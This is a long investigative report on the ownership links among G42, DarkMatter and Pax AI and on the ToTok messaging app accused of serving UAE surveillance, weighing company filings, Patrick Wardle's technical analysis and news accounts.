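The dates make it harder to work out what happened. G42 opened in 2018, and Xiao went to run it that year, but DarkMatter didn't announce the sale of its assets until October 2019. Pegasus could have moved with Xiao, or it could have joined him a year or more later as part of the sale. Or the company may not have moved, and Pegasus employees may have taken jobs with their former boss. The difference matters because a buyer usually gets a company's software and contracts, and perhaps data it holds for customers, while an employer that only hires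 its staff gets just what they know.

Some of the best evidence comes from company records that The Wire China examined in late 2023. It found that Pegasus had opened a subsidiary in Beijing in 2015, and that the records still listed Xiao as the subsidiary's executive director. Li Xiaoxu, the general manager of one of G42's Chinese subsidiaries, was also the supervisor of the Pegasus subsidiary, a post that under Chinese company law involves monitoring the directors. Zhou Xiaodong, the chief technology officer of G42's data-analysis company Presight, had previously worked at both Pegasus and MicroStrategy.

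Li's position is the strongest evidence of these. Xiao and Zhou could have changed jobs without any dealings between the two companies, but the data showed Li holding posts on both sides at the same time. The Pegasus subsidiary may have been dormant and its entry out of date. The findings also do not show who owned Pegasus by then.

The Wall Street Journal returned to G42's origins in July 2026 with *The CIA Operative Who Spied on the U.A.E*, an article about Jonny Gannon, a CIA officer who investigated G42. The article's headline and introduction concern the company's ties to China. Three outlets that summarised it treated DarkMatter very differently: the Belarusian news site Nasha Niva, in *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American*; the Indian broadcaster NDTV, in *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path To Advanced AI*; and The Jerusalem Post.

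| Summary of the Journal article | Xiao's past | Link between DarkMatter and G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasha Niva | He headed DarkMatter's artificial intelligence division | DarkMatter closed in 2019 and Xiao founded G42 "on its basis" |
| NDTV | He had "previous links to DarkMatter" | None beyond Xiao himself |
| The Jerusalem Post | US intelligence scrutinised him | No mention of DarkMatter |

The claim that Xiao built G42 on DarkMatter's base appears in only one of the three summaries, Nasha Niva's. The phrase "on its basis" is Nasha Niva's paraphrase of the Journal, not a quotation. It could mean that G42 bought part of DarkMatter, or only that G42 hired some of DarkMatter's people.

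Nasha Niva's chronology is also unreliable. It says Xiao founded G42 after DarkMatter closed in 2019, but G42 already existed in 2018. It says DarkMatter closed after employees admitted to hacking, but the managers made their admissions in September 2021. Nasha Niva also names Xiao as the founder, whereas The Wire China says Sheikh Tahnoon founded the company. These mistakes may come from condensing a long article, but the summary is too imprecise to establish what G42 inherited.

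Senate Banking Democrats, who set out to show that G42 was a security risk, cited Xiao's reported role in ToTok when they described his past, but not DarkMatter. The omission is not evidence against the DarkMatter link, but it suggests that the link was less familiar in Washington than ToTok, or seemed harder to prove.

### G42's denial

In January 2020, after the ToTok reports, G42 told the AP that it "has no connection to DarkMatter, whatsoever." It did not respond to the agency's further questions. The AP story appeared in iNFOnews and in The Star as *Co-creator defends suspected UAE spying app called ToTok* (2020).

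If "connection" has its ordinary meaning, the statement is wrong. G42's chief executive had run a DarkMatter subsidiary for about three years and left it less than two years before the start of 2020.

The statement could be true in a narrower sense, because it is in the present tense and Al Bannai had planned to sell all of DarkMatter's assets by the end of 2019. By January 2020, G42 may have had no shares in or contracts with DarkMatter, even if it had already taken over a DarkMatter unit. The denial does not mention Pegasus, Pax AI or the staff who had worked for DarkMatter. A statement that G42 had never acquired any part of Pegasus would have been more informative.

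DarkMatter's history is some reason to be wary of a blanket denial. Al Bannai told the AP in 2018 that his company took no part in offensive hacking and kept no stock of "zero day" exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. Three of its former managers later swore to a very different account. But DarkMatter's denial cannot show that G42's was dishonest.

### Successor, heir or shared staff

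Calling G42 the successor to DarkMatter overstates the link. The two companies coexisted for more than a year, and Al Bannai sold, or at least planned to sell, DarkMatter's assets to several buyers. The cyber business, which made DarkMatter notorious, reportedly went to Digital14. "Successor" also implies that G42 inherited Project Raven, and there is no public evidence that it did.

Asia Times, citing G42's website, reported in 2023 that the company's AI research team had grown from 30 people to more than 22,000 in five years. Former Pegasus employees may have been a large part of the original 30, but they can only be a small part of the later company. Their influence would be greatest at the top, where Xiao and Zhou both held senior posts.

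It is safest to say that DarkMatter and G42 shared staff, which company records and Xiao's own account of his career support, but this probably understates what happened. The head of Pegasus went straight to G42, one of his former colleagues became technology chief of G42's data-analysis company, and the two groups had an officer in common in China. Marczak, who has studied these companies more closely than most outsiders, thought a whole unit had moved.

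G42 is probably the successor to one DarkMatter unit, the data-analysis business that Xiao ran. A sale contract or register entry recording the transfer would confirm this, but nobody has produced one.

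## What ToTok collected and how it worked

ToTok, a free messaging and calling app, launched in August 2019, and Apple and Google had removed it from their stores by late December. Security researcher Patrick Wardle reverse-engineered the iPhone version that month, which provided good evidence of what data the app sent from a phone. The claim that the UAE government received that data depends mostly on statements by unnamed US officials.

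### Why the app spread

The UAE has long blocked internet calls on WhatsApp, Skype and similar apps, and iPhones sold there come without FaceTime. It is illegal to get around the block with a VPN, software that routes a connection through another country. Nearly all of the country's 9.4 million residents come from abroad, according to the AP's interview with ToTok co-founder Giacomo Ziani, published in the Daily Herald. ToTok let these residents call home for free without breaking the law.

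Publicity also helped ToTok gain users. Emirati media had been promoting it to expatriates as a free way to call their families, according to *Popular United Arab Emirates chat app ToTok is a government spy tool*, an AP report in the Los Angeles Times.

The regulator let ToTok operate after refusing much larger companies for years, and its reasons are less clear. Ziani told Kumar and Salim (2019), in *Free video calls app ToTok will be back on Google, Apple stores*, that the authorities had allowed the app as a "pilot project". He said it was new, had no market share and met the UAE's requirements, such as having staff who lived in the country. He told the AP that the regulator had approved it quickly, he thought because a small app would take less business than WhatsApp from the country's two telecoms companies, both majority-owned by the government.

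That explanation is reasonable for the first few weeks, but weaker for December, when ToTok had millions of downloads and was still exempt. The government may have wanted to listen in, or it may just have wanted a local company to succeed.

Estimates of ToTok's downloads vary. Ziani claimed two million in less than two months. Fortune reported that Google's store listed more than five million before the removal, and that the app had been among the most downloaded social apps in the United States the week before. SoS-VO's *Uninstall This Alleged Emirati Spy App From Your Phone Now*, a summary of a WIRED article, gives 7.5 million downloads from Google and 2.3 million from Apple. The analytics firm Sensor Tower counted over 10 million installs, according to Slashdot's *Google Confirms It Again Removed Alleged Spying Tool ToTok From Google Play* (2020). ToTok must have had fewer regular users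 than downloads, since some people try an app once and delete it.

### How Wardle examined the app

Wardle once worked for the US National Security Agency and specialises in the security of Apple devices. The New York Times asked him to examine ToTok while the newspaper was preparing its report. *Mass Surveillance, is an (un)Complicated Business* (Wardle, 2019) describes his method step by step. He also posted the decrypted app and the traffic he had recorded so that others could check his findings.

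Apple encrypts the apps in its store, and an iPhone normally prevents its owner from inspecting them. Wardle therefore jailbroke a phone, using a security flaw to remove Apple's restrictions. He then ran a program that produced a readable copy of ToTok in under ten seconds.

Reading the app's traffic took more work because ToTok encrypted its connections. Wardle sent the traffic through a proxy, a program on his computer that could decrypt data passing between the phone and the internet. ToTok would normally have rejected this connection because it used certificate pinning, which checks that the app is connected to its own server. On a jailbroken phone, he could turn that check off. Pinning is a common security measure and doesn't suggest that the developers had something to hide.

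He called his analysis a basic triage. He had little time and more than 25 megabytes of code, so he did not read all of it. He also examined only the iPhone version. According to WIRED's figures, about three-quarters of downloads were of the Android version, which is a separate program.

### What left the phone

An iPhone app must ask permission and give a reason before it uses sensitive data. Wardle found ToTok's reasons in a settings file inside the app. The table compares these reasons with the data he reported seeing in the app's traffic.

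| Permission | Reason the app gave | Data Wardle reported leaving the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Finding friends who use ToTok | The entire address book, to a ToTok server |
| Location | Local weather | Exact coordinates, to a weather service's server |
| Photos | Sending and saving pictures | Pictures the user chose to send, to a ToTok server |
| Camera | Taking photos and videos | None reported separately |
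| Microphone | Voice messages and calls | No hidden recordings reported |
| Calendar | Reminders of ToTok events | None reported |
| Siri | Calling contacts by voice | None reported |

The most important item ToTok sought was the user's address book. Once a user granted access, the app tried to upload every contact, with fields for each person's phone numbers, email addresses, birthday, employer, job title and any notes the user had made about them. Wardle told Malicious Life, Cybereason's podcast, that the app did this repeatedly, for example when the user restarted it. He said messaging apps often need contacts to find a user's friends, but he found it slightly unusual for an app to take the whole address book repeatedly.

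An app can find a user's friends with phone numbers alone, so ToTok didn't need contacts' employers or the notes saved about them. The operator may have collected this extra data deliberately, or a programmer may have found it easier to copy every field than to select a few. Either way, the operator received details of people who had never installed ToTok or agreed to its terms. With address books from enough users, it could map who knew whom across much of the country.

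ToTok sent the phone's exact coordinates to an address belonging to a weather service, so the recorded request is not evidence that ToTok's operator received them. The weather service could have passed them on, but whether it did cannot be determined from the traffic. The permission in the settings file covered location only while the app was in use. That access could reveal where someone was each time they opened ToTok, but it is poorly suited to following them all day.

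Most other traffic went to a single ToTok server. Wardle told the podcast that this server was in the UAE, because its security certificate named Abu Dhabi. But the certificate was self-signed, so its maker could have entered any location without an outside authority checking it. The certificate is good evidence that someone associated with the server gave an Emirati address, but weaker evidence of where the server was. Some profile pictures came from a server run by Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company.

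Wardle also concluded that ToTok consisted largely of code from YeeCall, an existing Chinese calling app. File names, a Facebook identifier and a server address inside ToTok referred to YeeCall. Ziani told the Khaleej Times that ToTok was not a copy, which is hard to reconcile with those references. Wardle did not think the borrowing was sinister in itself, since Breej Holding, the listed developer, could have licensed the code to release an app quickly.

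He found no exploits, backdoors (hidden ways into the phone) or malware. As far as he could tell, ToTok did only what it claimed to do.

### Why ToTok needed no malware

ToTok could collect its users' data without an exploit. Users gave the app their contacts when they tapped "allow", and their messages went through the company's servers. An operator that wanted to spy on them could do it on those servers, where neither the users nor Wardle could see.

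End-to-end encryption would have limited this. With it, only the devices in a conversation hold the keys to unlock its messages, so the company's servers pass along data they can't read. Other apps encrypt messages only on the way to the server, which protects users from somebody listening in on the local network but leaves the unlocked messages on the server, where the operator can copy them or give them to someone else.

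Wardle could not determine in December which kind of app ToTok was. A picture he sent was compressed and encrypted before it left the phone, but he did not establish who held the key. The privacy policy said that ToTok stored data "heavily encrypted" to keep out its local engineers and physical intruders. He pointed out that this seemed to cover only stored data. The policy also left open whether anyone else in the company could decrypt that data.

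By February he was more definite, telling Ars Technica that the operation he had in mind would route all messages, videos and pictures through ToTok's servers without end-to-end encryption. The article, which survives on Blockcast as *Google removes, reinstates, and removes ToTok app said to spy for UAE*, describes no new test to support this. His claim is probably right, because companies that offer end-to-end encryption usually advertise it, and the developers' published defences do not mention it. But it is an expert's judgment, so it deserves less weight than the address-book upload, which he recorded.

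Even good end-to-end encryption would have protected only the contents of messages. The operator would still have had users' address books, and in most such systems it would also have known who contacted whom and when.

Wardle's post describes how a government could use such an app. The government would ban the popular services, offer a free replacement, get it through Apple's review, promote it with fake reviews and wait for people to install it. In the first phase, the app's data would show who talked to whom and perhaps what they said. In the second, the government would pick out a few people and attack their phones with expensive hacking tools.

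The economics make sense because the exploits behind Karma, DarkMatter's iPhone-hacking tool, were expensive, and Apple's updates blunted them. An app that uses only permitted features costs much less and keeps working after an update. The timing fits less well, because the UAE had banned internet calls years before ToTok appeared. The government did not need to create a market for the app, though it could have taken advantage of the existing one. Wardle also offered no proof that the reviews were fake. Ars Technica said a government campaign might have inflated them, but that much of the app's popularity was probably genuine.

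### What the New York Times reported

On December 22, 2019, The New York Times published an investigation based on its own reporting and on US officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment. The investigation's central claim, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Alleged Emirati Spy App Returns to Google Play Store*, was that the UAE government used ToTok "to try to track every conversation, movement, relationship, appointment, sound and image" of its users.

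Wardle's evidence supports some parts of that sentence much better than others. "Relationship" is the best supported, because he recorded the app uploading address books. "Conversation" is plausible if ToTok lacked end-to-end encryption. For "image", he saw only pictures that users had chosen to send, and no sign that the app copied the rest of their photo library. The coordinates sent to the weather service partly support "movement". The only support for "appointment" and "sound" is that the app asked to use the calendar and the microphone, as many calling apps do.

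None of his findings identify the government as a recipient. That claim, the most serious, comes from the officials, and the public has not seen the assessment they described. The words "try to" also describe only what the government wanted, leaving open how much it got.

ToTok's privacy policy allowed the company to share personal data with "group companies", as MacRumors noted. These might have included G42 businesses, since the AP found that G42 was ToTok's sole registered shareholder. Many companies reserve the same right, and the clause does not show that ToTok used it.

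An American diplomat told the AP that embassy and consular staff in the UAE had received orders to remove ToTok from government devices. The orders came only after the Times published its report, so they may have reflected the classified assessment or just been a sensible precaution after an alarming news story. Wardle's guess, which he called hypothetical, was that an official went to the Times because Americans had started using the app.

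Wardle's clean result does little to settle whether ToTok was spying, because a government-run app built to pass Apple's review would have looked much the same to him as a legitimate app built on the same borrowed code. The case that ToTok was a spying tool therefore depends on how much one trusts the officials and on who owned the company.

### The developers' defence

In its first response, on December 23, ToTok blamed a "technical issue" for the app's absence from the stores and said it had high security standards, but did not directly address the spying claim. Ziani later called the accusation a "complete fabrication" in the interview with Kumar and Salim, and said ToTok was an independent start-up with no government ties. He suggested that the accusation was motivated by jealousy or the trade war between the United States and China. The AP reported that he gave no evidence for such claims.

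Ziani also told the AP that ToTok did not collect data from conversations and that it asked for the same access as other communication apps. The claim about access is largely fair, but outsiders could have tested the claim about conversations only by inspecting the company's servers. Ziani had invited Apple and Google to visit ToTok's office, but a visit would not have been enough to test that claim unless it included the servers and their access records.

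The AP reported that Emirati authorities insisted they prohibit data breaches and "unlawful interception". This statement does not rule out government interception of messages in ways that Emirati law allows.

The founders' main evidence was Wardle's analysis. In a note on ToTok's website, reproduced in Gulf News' *ToTok, spying tool allegations*, they wrote that a former National Security Agency employee had cleared the app. They quoted Wardle as finding that it "simply does what it claims to do" and nothing more, and, after an ellipsis, that it had no exploits, backdoors or malware. They added that their accusers had requested the analysis.

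The founders cut Wardle's reference to surveillance from that quotation and joined the remaining pieces with an ellipsis. His first sentence ended at "nothing more". His next sentence said that, if ToTok really was designed for spying, its ordinary functions were "the genius of the whole mass surveillance operation". That sentence ended with the words about exploits, backdoors and malware, which explained why the scheme would work.

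Wardle told Malicious Life that ToTok's founders had used his words "fully out of context" and that this made them "look even more guilty". He was right about the quotation, but his inference of guilt is weaker, since honest founders under attack might also quote an expert selectively. The sentence ToTok's founders cut was also conditional, so restoring it shows only that Wardle had never declared the company trustworthy and adds no evidence that ToTok was spying.

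### What Apple and Google did

Google and Apple had repeatedly approved ToTok as its developers updated it. Google removed it on December 19, according to Android Police's *ToTok messaging app quietly returns to Play Store after spying accusations* (2020), and Apple removed it around the same time. The Times had already asked both companies for comment. Google said the app had broken its policies but did not say which ones, and Apple said it was investigating. People who had already installed ToTok could keep using it.

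On January 4, 2020, Google allowed an updated version of ToTok back into the Play Store. The new version showed users the privacy policy and asked more clearly for access to their contacts, according to MacSurfer's copy of a WIRED article, *An Alleged Spy App Puts Apple in a Bind*. These changes suggest that Google treated ToTok's problem as poor consent notices, which its developers could fix. The changes would not have affected what happened to the data on ToTok's servers.

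Google removed ToTok again on February 14, according to 9to5Google's *Messaging app ToTok, allegedly used for mass spying, removed from Google Play* (2020). This time its security scanner, Play Protect, also warned people who had the app on their phones that it "tries to spy on your personal data", such as text messages, photos, audio recordings and call history. ToTok told users to ignore the warning, according to Cluley's *ToTok chat app tells users to ignore Google's spyware warning*. The company said the stores had acted without any evidence.

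Google never publicly explained the second removal. It may have found something in the Android version, which Wardle had not examined, or learned something about the company behind ToTok from another source. The warning may also have been standard wording for any app that Google classed as spyware. Google's direct accusation carries some weight because it could inspect the app, but outsiders have no finding to check.

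Antivirus results are also inconclusive. On the day the Times published its story, Motherboard submitted the Android app to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, and none of them flagged it. By the time Google reinstated ToTok in January, three security companies were marking the same file as malicious. They may have been reacting to the news, or they may have examined the code more closely.

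Apple kept ToTok out of its store throughout this period. Wardle thought Apple would set a bad precedent either way. If it banned an app over alleged government ties, China could call WhatsApp an American spying tool and demand that Apple ban it too. Restoring ToTok would signal to governments that they could run surveillance apps as long as the code followed the rules.

After the removals, Android users could still get ToTok from its own website and from the app stores of phone makers such as Samsung and Huawei. People who download apps outside Google's store are easier to fool with a fake. In October 2025 the security company ESET (2025) reported two families of Android spyware disguised as ToTok, apparently aimed at people in the UAE, but did not say who was behind them. Lookout's *Beyond BITTER* (2026) linked the spyware, with moderate confidence, to hackers for hire with ties to BITTER,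 a group suspected of working for the Indian government. Lookout could not identify the hackers' client.

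## Who built and owned ToTok

In January 2020, G42 confirmed to the AP that it was the registered shareholder in ToTok Technology Ltd, one of several companies behind the app, according to the Samoa Observer's version of the story. Who was behind those companies is less certain. The best work on that question is *A Breej Too Far*, a post that Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab published the same month. Wardle cited it in his analysis of the app, and Marczak later explained his method on Cybereason's podcast.

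### How Marczak traced the companies

People who suspected ToTok of spying had asked Citizen Lab to investigate the app. Marczak began with the developer's name. Apple's store listed Breej Holding, which sounded Arabic to him, while Google's store gave an address in Singapore. He wondered why one app would have publishers in two places.

Breej's address was in Abu Dhabi Global Market, an economic free zone with its own business law. Marczak searched for Breej in the zone's public online register, which lists companies' directors and owners.

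He found another company through the app's code, which used security certificates containing the name ToTok Technology. The register listed a company of that name, with its own director. Certificates can carry a false name, so these would be weak evidence alone, but they are more convincing because the name matched a real company in the same free zone as Breej.

Marczak also found that the app was previously called "Group 42 IM", with "IM" presumably standing for instant messaging. He thought the same team had probably developed it under both names. *Le polémique sur l'application chiffrée TOTOK accusée de construire un narratif trompeur*, a case study from the French business school EGE that draws on his post, says the app became ToTok in July 2019, a month before its launch.

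The old name is the best public evidence that G42 helped build ToTok as well as holding shares in it, because an investor rarely puts its own name on a start-up's unfinished product. But the name is harder to check than a register entry, and Marczak did not say on the podcast where he had found it.

### The directors and Sheikh Tahnoon

The register listed Hassan al-Rumaithi as Breej's only director. Marczak found al-Rumaithi's birthday in a voter registration record. News reports gave the same birthday for a jiu-jitsu and mixed martial arts fighter called Hassan al-Rumaithi, and described him as Sheikh Tahnoon's adopted son. The sheikh is also a jiu-jitsu enthusiast and, according to Marczak, brought the sport to the Middle East.

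The matching birthday makes it very likely that the voter and the fighter were the same man, but it does not show that he was Breej's director. Marczak may have had a full name or birth date from the register that justified that link, but he did not mention one on the podcast.

The other companies' directors make it less likely that the matching names are a coincidence. G42's only registered director was Hamad Khalfan al-Shamsi, whom Marczak identified as the public relations manager of Sheikh Tahnoon's office. ToTok Technology's only director was Osama al-Ahdali, an executive at Royal Group, one of the conglomerates the sheikh chairs. Even if Breej's director was a different Hassan al-Rumaithi, the sole directors of G42 and ToTok Technology both worked for Sheikh Tahnoon.

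Al-Shamsi's directorship was probably a formality. Peng Xiao ran G42 as chief executive, and there is no public sign that al-Shamsi, a public relations manager, made decisions about messaging apps. Still, a company's only director normally has the legal power to act for it, so it matters that he came from the sheikh's office. Sheikh Tahnoon now chairs G42 openly, which makes it more plausible that al-Shamsi was representing him. No later evidence of this kind has shown who was behind Breej. The podcast's narrator said al-Rumaithi had probably never directed a company, but offered no evidence.

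Marczak had come across Sheikh Tahnoon before. Researchers found that spyware used against an activist in the UAE in 2012, made by the Italian company Hacking Team, connected back to the sheikh's offices. According to Marczak, documents later leaked from Hacking Team showed that an entity headed by the sheikh had bought licences to spy on 1,000 people at once. That history makes a surveillance motive for ToTok more plausible, but it is not evidence about the app itself.

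### What the filings show

The AP looked up the companies too, and obtained business records from Singapore. The table combines its findings with Marczak's, as of the start of 2020.

| Company | Connection with the app | Registered shareholder | Sole director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breej Holding Ltd | Developer named in Apple's store | Not reported | Hassan al-Rumaithi |
| ToTok Technology Ltd | Named in the app's certificates | G42 | Osama al-Ahdali |
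| ToTok Pte | Singapore company named in Google's store | Manoj Paul | Not reported |
| G42 | Its name was on the earlier version | Not reported | Hamad al-Shamsi |

Manoj Paul listed an address in Etihad Towers in Abu Dhabi. On LinkedIn he described himself as G42's general counsel and head of group operations. He declined to speak to the AP. So G42 held one ToTok company directly, and its general counsel held another in his own name. The most likely explanation is that he held the shares for an employer or client, as lawyers often do, but the records did not show for whom.

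G42 owned ToTok Technology, but saying that it also owned Breej would be a guess. Marczak and the AP identified Breej's director but did not report who owned its shares.

The entries for Breej and ToTok Technology disappeared from the free zone's online register after the spying reports. They came back on the night of December 31, 2019, after a reporter asked about them, according to the Samoa Observer's version of the AP story. Joan Lew, a spokeswoman for the zone, blamed a "data migration" problem. A real migration problem would probably have affected other companies too, and the AP did not report whether it had. The timing is suspicious, but the disappearance had little lasting effect because the records returned and G42 confirmed the most important entry.

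### The founders and the YeeCall code

ToTok's public founders described the company as an independent start-up. Giacomo Ziani told the Khaleej Times that Long Ruan, who had run the calling app YeeCall in China, saw demand for such services in the Middle East and met him on a visit to the UAE. Ziani was then working in business development. The two men found two private local investors and used Breej's Apple developer account while the business was in "incubation". They set up the ToTok company in August 2019.

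Ziani did not name G42, which held all of ToTok Technology's registered shares, in that interview. Days later he told the AP that he had met Long through G42, which he called a business "incubator". This is compatible with his earlier account.

Marczak found more about the founders in Google's cached copies of their online profiles. According to EGE, Ziani's profile still listed him in December 2019 as G42's marketing and communications manager, while Long's listed him as YeeCall's chief operating officer from September 2017. Between December 21 and 27, both profiles changed to show the men as ToTok co-founders since August. The edits came in the week of the spying allegations and made the two men look more independent of their old employers, though people often update their profiles late, and the founders may simply have wanted theirs to be accurate once reporters were looking.

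An incubator usually gives a new business office space, advice or money, often in return for a minority stake. Ziani's description of G42 as an incubator would be more convincing if he and Long had owned most of ToTok Technology, but the register listed neither as a shareholder. They may have been promised shares privately. Ziani also told the AP that ToTok had another substantial investor, whom he declined to name. That investor may have lent money, or G42 may have held shares on the investor's behalf.

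Other signs suggested that ToTok was not an ordinary start-up. In December 2019 users of Botim, a paid calling service in the UAE, received a message urging them to switch to ToTok, which was free. Ziani told the Khaleej Times that this was a test of how users moved between the apps, and that ToTok was exploring a collaboration with Botim. Botim seems to have had little reason to help a free rival take its customers unless it expected something in return. Ziani also wanted ToTok to handle payments, as China's WeChat does, and the AP found that G42 appeared to have already filed paperwork for a payment company in Abu Dhabi. If that company was meant for ToTok, G42 was helping to plan the business as well as funding it.

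Most of the code came from China. Ziani said ToTok had bought YeeCall's code to save time and had since changed it so much that ToTok was no longer a copy. That explains the YeeCall traces Wardle found in the app. EGE identifies the Chinese company as YiKuaiHuDong Beijing Technology, and says Marczak connected it with ToTok, Breej and G42 through a shared certificate. Software that shares a certificate often has the same operator, but here the certificate could have come with the purchased code. There is no public evidence that YeeCall's Chinese owners had access to ToTok's data after the sale.

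YeeCall's developers wrote ToTok's original code, and a team at G42 or closely tied to the company probably adapted it. Ziani and Long may have led that work. But Marczak doubted that ToTok was an organically funded start-up, because he could find no earlier discussion of the project by either man.

### Pax AI and the shared building

Unnamed US officials linked ToTok to the data-mining firm Pax AI. Pax AI shared a building with the UAE's signals intelligence agency, though this proves little by itself. A photo caption in the New York Times' *It Seemed Like a Popular Chat App. It’s Secretly a Spy Tool* identifies the building as the Aldar Building in Abu Dhabi.

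The AP found that G42's website listed Pax AI as a subsidiary. Job advertisements for Pax AI mentioned Pegasus, the old DarkMatter data unit, and Ziani used the two names interchangeably when he spoke to the reporter. This evidence is much stronger than an anonymous dossier's claim that Pegasus had changed its name. G42 had little reason to list a company it did not own, and a firm's recruiters would normally know its former name. By January 2020 Pax AI was almost certainly part of G42 and very probably Pegasus under a new name.

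Pax AI's role in ToTok is less clear. EGE argues that the firm had the skills to store and analyze the data from a mass surveillance operation, which may be true, but many companies have those skills. The officials linked Pax AI to ToTok, which could mean that it received users' data, helped to develop the app or just shared staff with it. The published summaries of the assessment do not specify which.

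### DarkMatter's front or G42's company

Some accounts describe ToTok as a front for DarkMatter, and others trace it to G42. The DarkMatter account originated with the Times, which reported that Breej was "most likely a front company affiliated with DarkMatter". According to the passage Wardle quoted, the newspaper based this on a technical analysis and interviews with computer security experts. The Times worded this claim cautiously and published it before the AP reported what the company register showed.

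The filings suggest that G42, not DarkMatter, owned ToTok. They list G42 as ToTok Technology's shareholder, and none of the reported entries lists DarkMatter as a shareholder of any company connected with the app. The most likely reason for the confusion is Pax AI, a former DarkMatter unit that was part of G42 when the Times story appeared, or within days of it. An expert who recognised the people involved might well have linked the app to DarkMatter. DarkMatter was also selling its businesses that autumn, so an analyst using information from early 2019 could have attributed the unit to DarkMatter, which was still correct at that time.

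ToTok is therefore best described as a G42 company with a probable link to DarkMatter through former DarkMatter staff. That link might have mattered a great deal if the staff brought data-analysis tools or intelligence contacts with them. But there is no public evidence that DarkMatter owned ToTok or gave it orders.

On February 5, 2020, DarkMatter denied any connection with the development or distribution of ToTok, which it called "TokTok", and said it had no knowledge of the company or people responsible. It was replying to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations of abuse and published the reply as *Response from DarkMatter* (2020).

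The first part of that denial is consistent with the filings. The second part is hard to believe if "the company" means G42, because G42's chief executive ran a DarkMatter subsidiary until 2018. DarkMatter may have meant Breej, the only developer named in most early reports, in which case the second part could be true.

G42 acknowledged its shares but told the AP that it had no connection with DarkMatter. The AP reported that other former DarkMatter and Pegasus employees besides Xiao were working at G42, according to their LinkedIn profiles. Ziani said he had not known about the intelligence ties of people and companies linked to ToTok, and that reporters should put such questions to them. He may have been telling the truth, since a marketing manager asked to front a calling app would not necessarily have known who could read the data on its servers.

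Later retellings have often merged these companies:

- CTech's *Emirati Spying App Is Linked to Company Employing Former NSO Programmers*, published just after the Times story, connects the app to Israeli spyware experts. Those experts worked at a research centre in Cyprus owned by a DarkMatter affiliate, and the article offers no evidence that they worked on ToTok. It does not mention G42.
- Cybereason's narrator says that Group 42 changed its name to Breej Holding. The register had separate entries for the two companies, with different directors, and G42 was still using its own name when it wrote to the AP.
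- SMEX's *ToTok, Baz and others* (2025), by a digital-rights group, says simply that G42 developed the app. This is closer to the evidence, but it turns Marczak's inference into a fact. The article also says ToTok was not available from Apple, although it had been until December 2019.
- Senate Banking Democrats wrote that Peng Xiao had run the app. He ran the company that owned its shares, and none of the reported filings gives him a post at ToTok.

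The differences affect who might have had the data. If the "group companies" in ToTok's privacy policy were companies under common ownership, as the phrase usually means, they would have included G42 and Pax AI. They would have included DarkMatter only if it shared an owner with G42, which nobody has shown.

### What ownership leaves unproved

As ToTok Technology's only registered shareholder, G42 would normally have been able to replace its director and set its policy, and could probably have obtained users' data. G42 therefore bears some responsibility for how ToTok handled that data, even if Ziani and Long ran the app day to day. The directors' ties also place ToTok within the business circle of the UAE's national security adviser, which makes the US officials' account more credible than it would be for an app with unrelated owners.

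None of the public filings shows which company ran ToTok's servers, who had the passwords, or whether the Signals Intelligence Agency ever received a copy of the data. According to EGE, ToTok's privacy policy allowed it to share data with state services and officials, but that does not show that it did.

The government could also have obtained the data without owning ToTok. Konur Metehan Durmaz, a policy analyst at SMEX, said governments can demand user data from any calling app and ban those that refuse. If the UAE did this with ToTok, the app's ownership would have mattered mainly because a company run by the sheikh's associates was unlikely to resist.

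The data's current location is also unknown. ToTok's servers probably held many users' address books, and many of the phone numbers will still be correct. No published record shows that ToTok deleted the data, sold it or passed it to another G42 company. A G42 subsidiary or a government agency may have a copy, or someone may have wiped the servers when the app failed.

Former users have few ways to find out what happened to their data. The UAE's federal data-protection law came into force in January 2022, but SMEX notes that it does not apply to government bodies that hold personal data. G42 could answer part of the question by saying what happened to ToTok's servers and letting an outside auditor check any deletion records, though an audit of G42 could not rule out a copy held by the state.

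## Who controls G42 now and what surveillance work it does

Sheikh Tahnoon is still chairman of G42 and Peng Xiao is still its chief executive, but its shareholders have changed a good deal since January 2020, when G42 was answering questions about ToTok. Microsoft and Silver Lake have both invested since then.

G42 has also expanded its work in security and communications. It bought CPX, a cybersecurity company, in October 2024. It led a large investment in AstraTech, which owns Botim, the calling app whose users received a message in 2019 urging them to switch to ToTok.

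### Shareholders and board

Press reports describe Sheikh Tahnoon as G42's controlling shareholder. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026) names three other investors: Microsoft, Silver Lake and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. Mubadala acquired its shares in 2020, when it transferred two technology companies to G42, including the data-centre operator Khazna. It still held a minority stake in May 2026, according to The Circuit's *Core42 expands AI business in New York amid growing demand* (2026). So the state itself owns part of G42, apart from any shares its officials own personally. These accounts do not give the size of each stake.

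The board's known members, with their main posts, are:

| Director | Main post |
|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon, chairman | UAE national security adviser |
| Peng Xiao | Group chief executive of G42 |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Chief executive of Mubadala |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | Chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department |
| Brad Smith | President of Microsoft |
| Egon Durban | Co-chief executive of Silver Lake |
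| Martin Edelman | American lawyer |

Smith's seat came with Microsoft's 2024 investment, which also brought a binding security agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post. As a director, he can question executives, ask for records, and resign. A public resignation by the president of Microsoft would seriously hurt G42 in Washington. But three of the seven directors hold senior Emirati state posts or run a state fund, and a fourth, Xiao, works for the chairman. If the board decides by simple majority, the Americans cannot outvote these four. Microsoft may have negotiated a veto over certain decisions, as large minority investors commonly do, but nobody has published its shareholder agreement.

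A board seat is also a poor way to detect spying. Directors see what executives show them, and an intelligence agency that wanted a customer's data would not need to involve the board. It could approach an engineer at a subsidiary and order him to keep quiet.

### A chairman who is also the national security adviser

G42's chairman helps set the priorities of government agencies that could secretly demand the company's data. A chairman can normally respond to such a demand by objecting, going to court or resigning, but G42's chairman would be on both sides of any dispute.

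Because he holds both posts, G42 has no independent person at the top whose job is to resist the security services. His title does not prove that he runs the Signals Intelligence Agency day to day, or that he has ever asked G42 for anyone's data.

Sheikh Tahnoon has also negotiated for both G42 and the UAE. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a Wall Street Journal report that he approached the White House directly after the Iran war began. The US eased its chip rules for both G42 and the UAE government in July 2026. NDTV, also citing the Journal, reports that he had earlier spent months trying to convince American officials that the UAE would meet their conditions, and had agreed to outside compliance checks.

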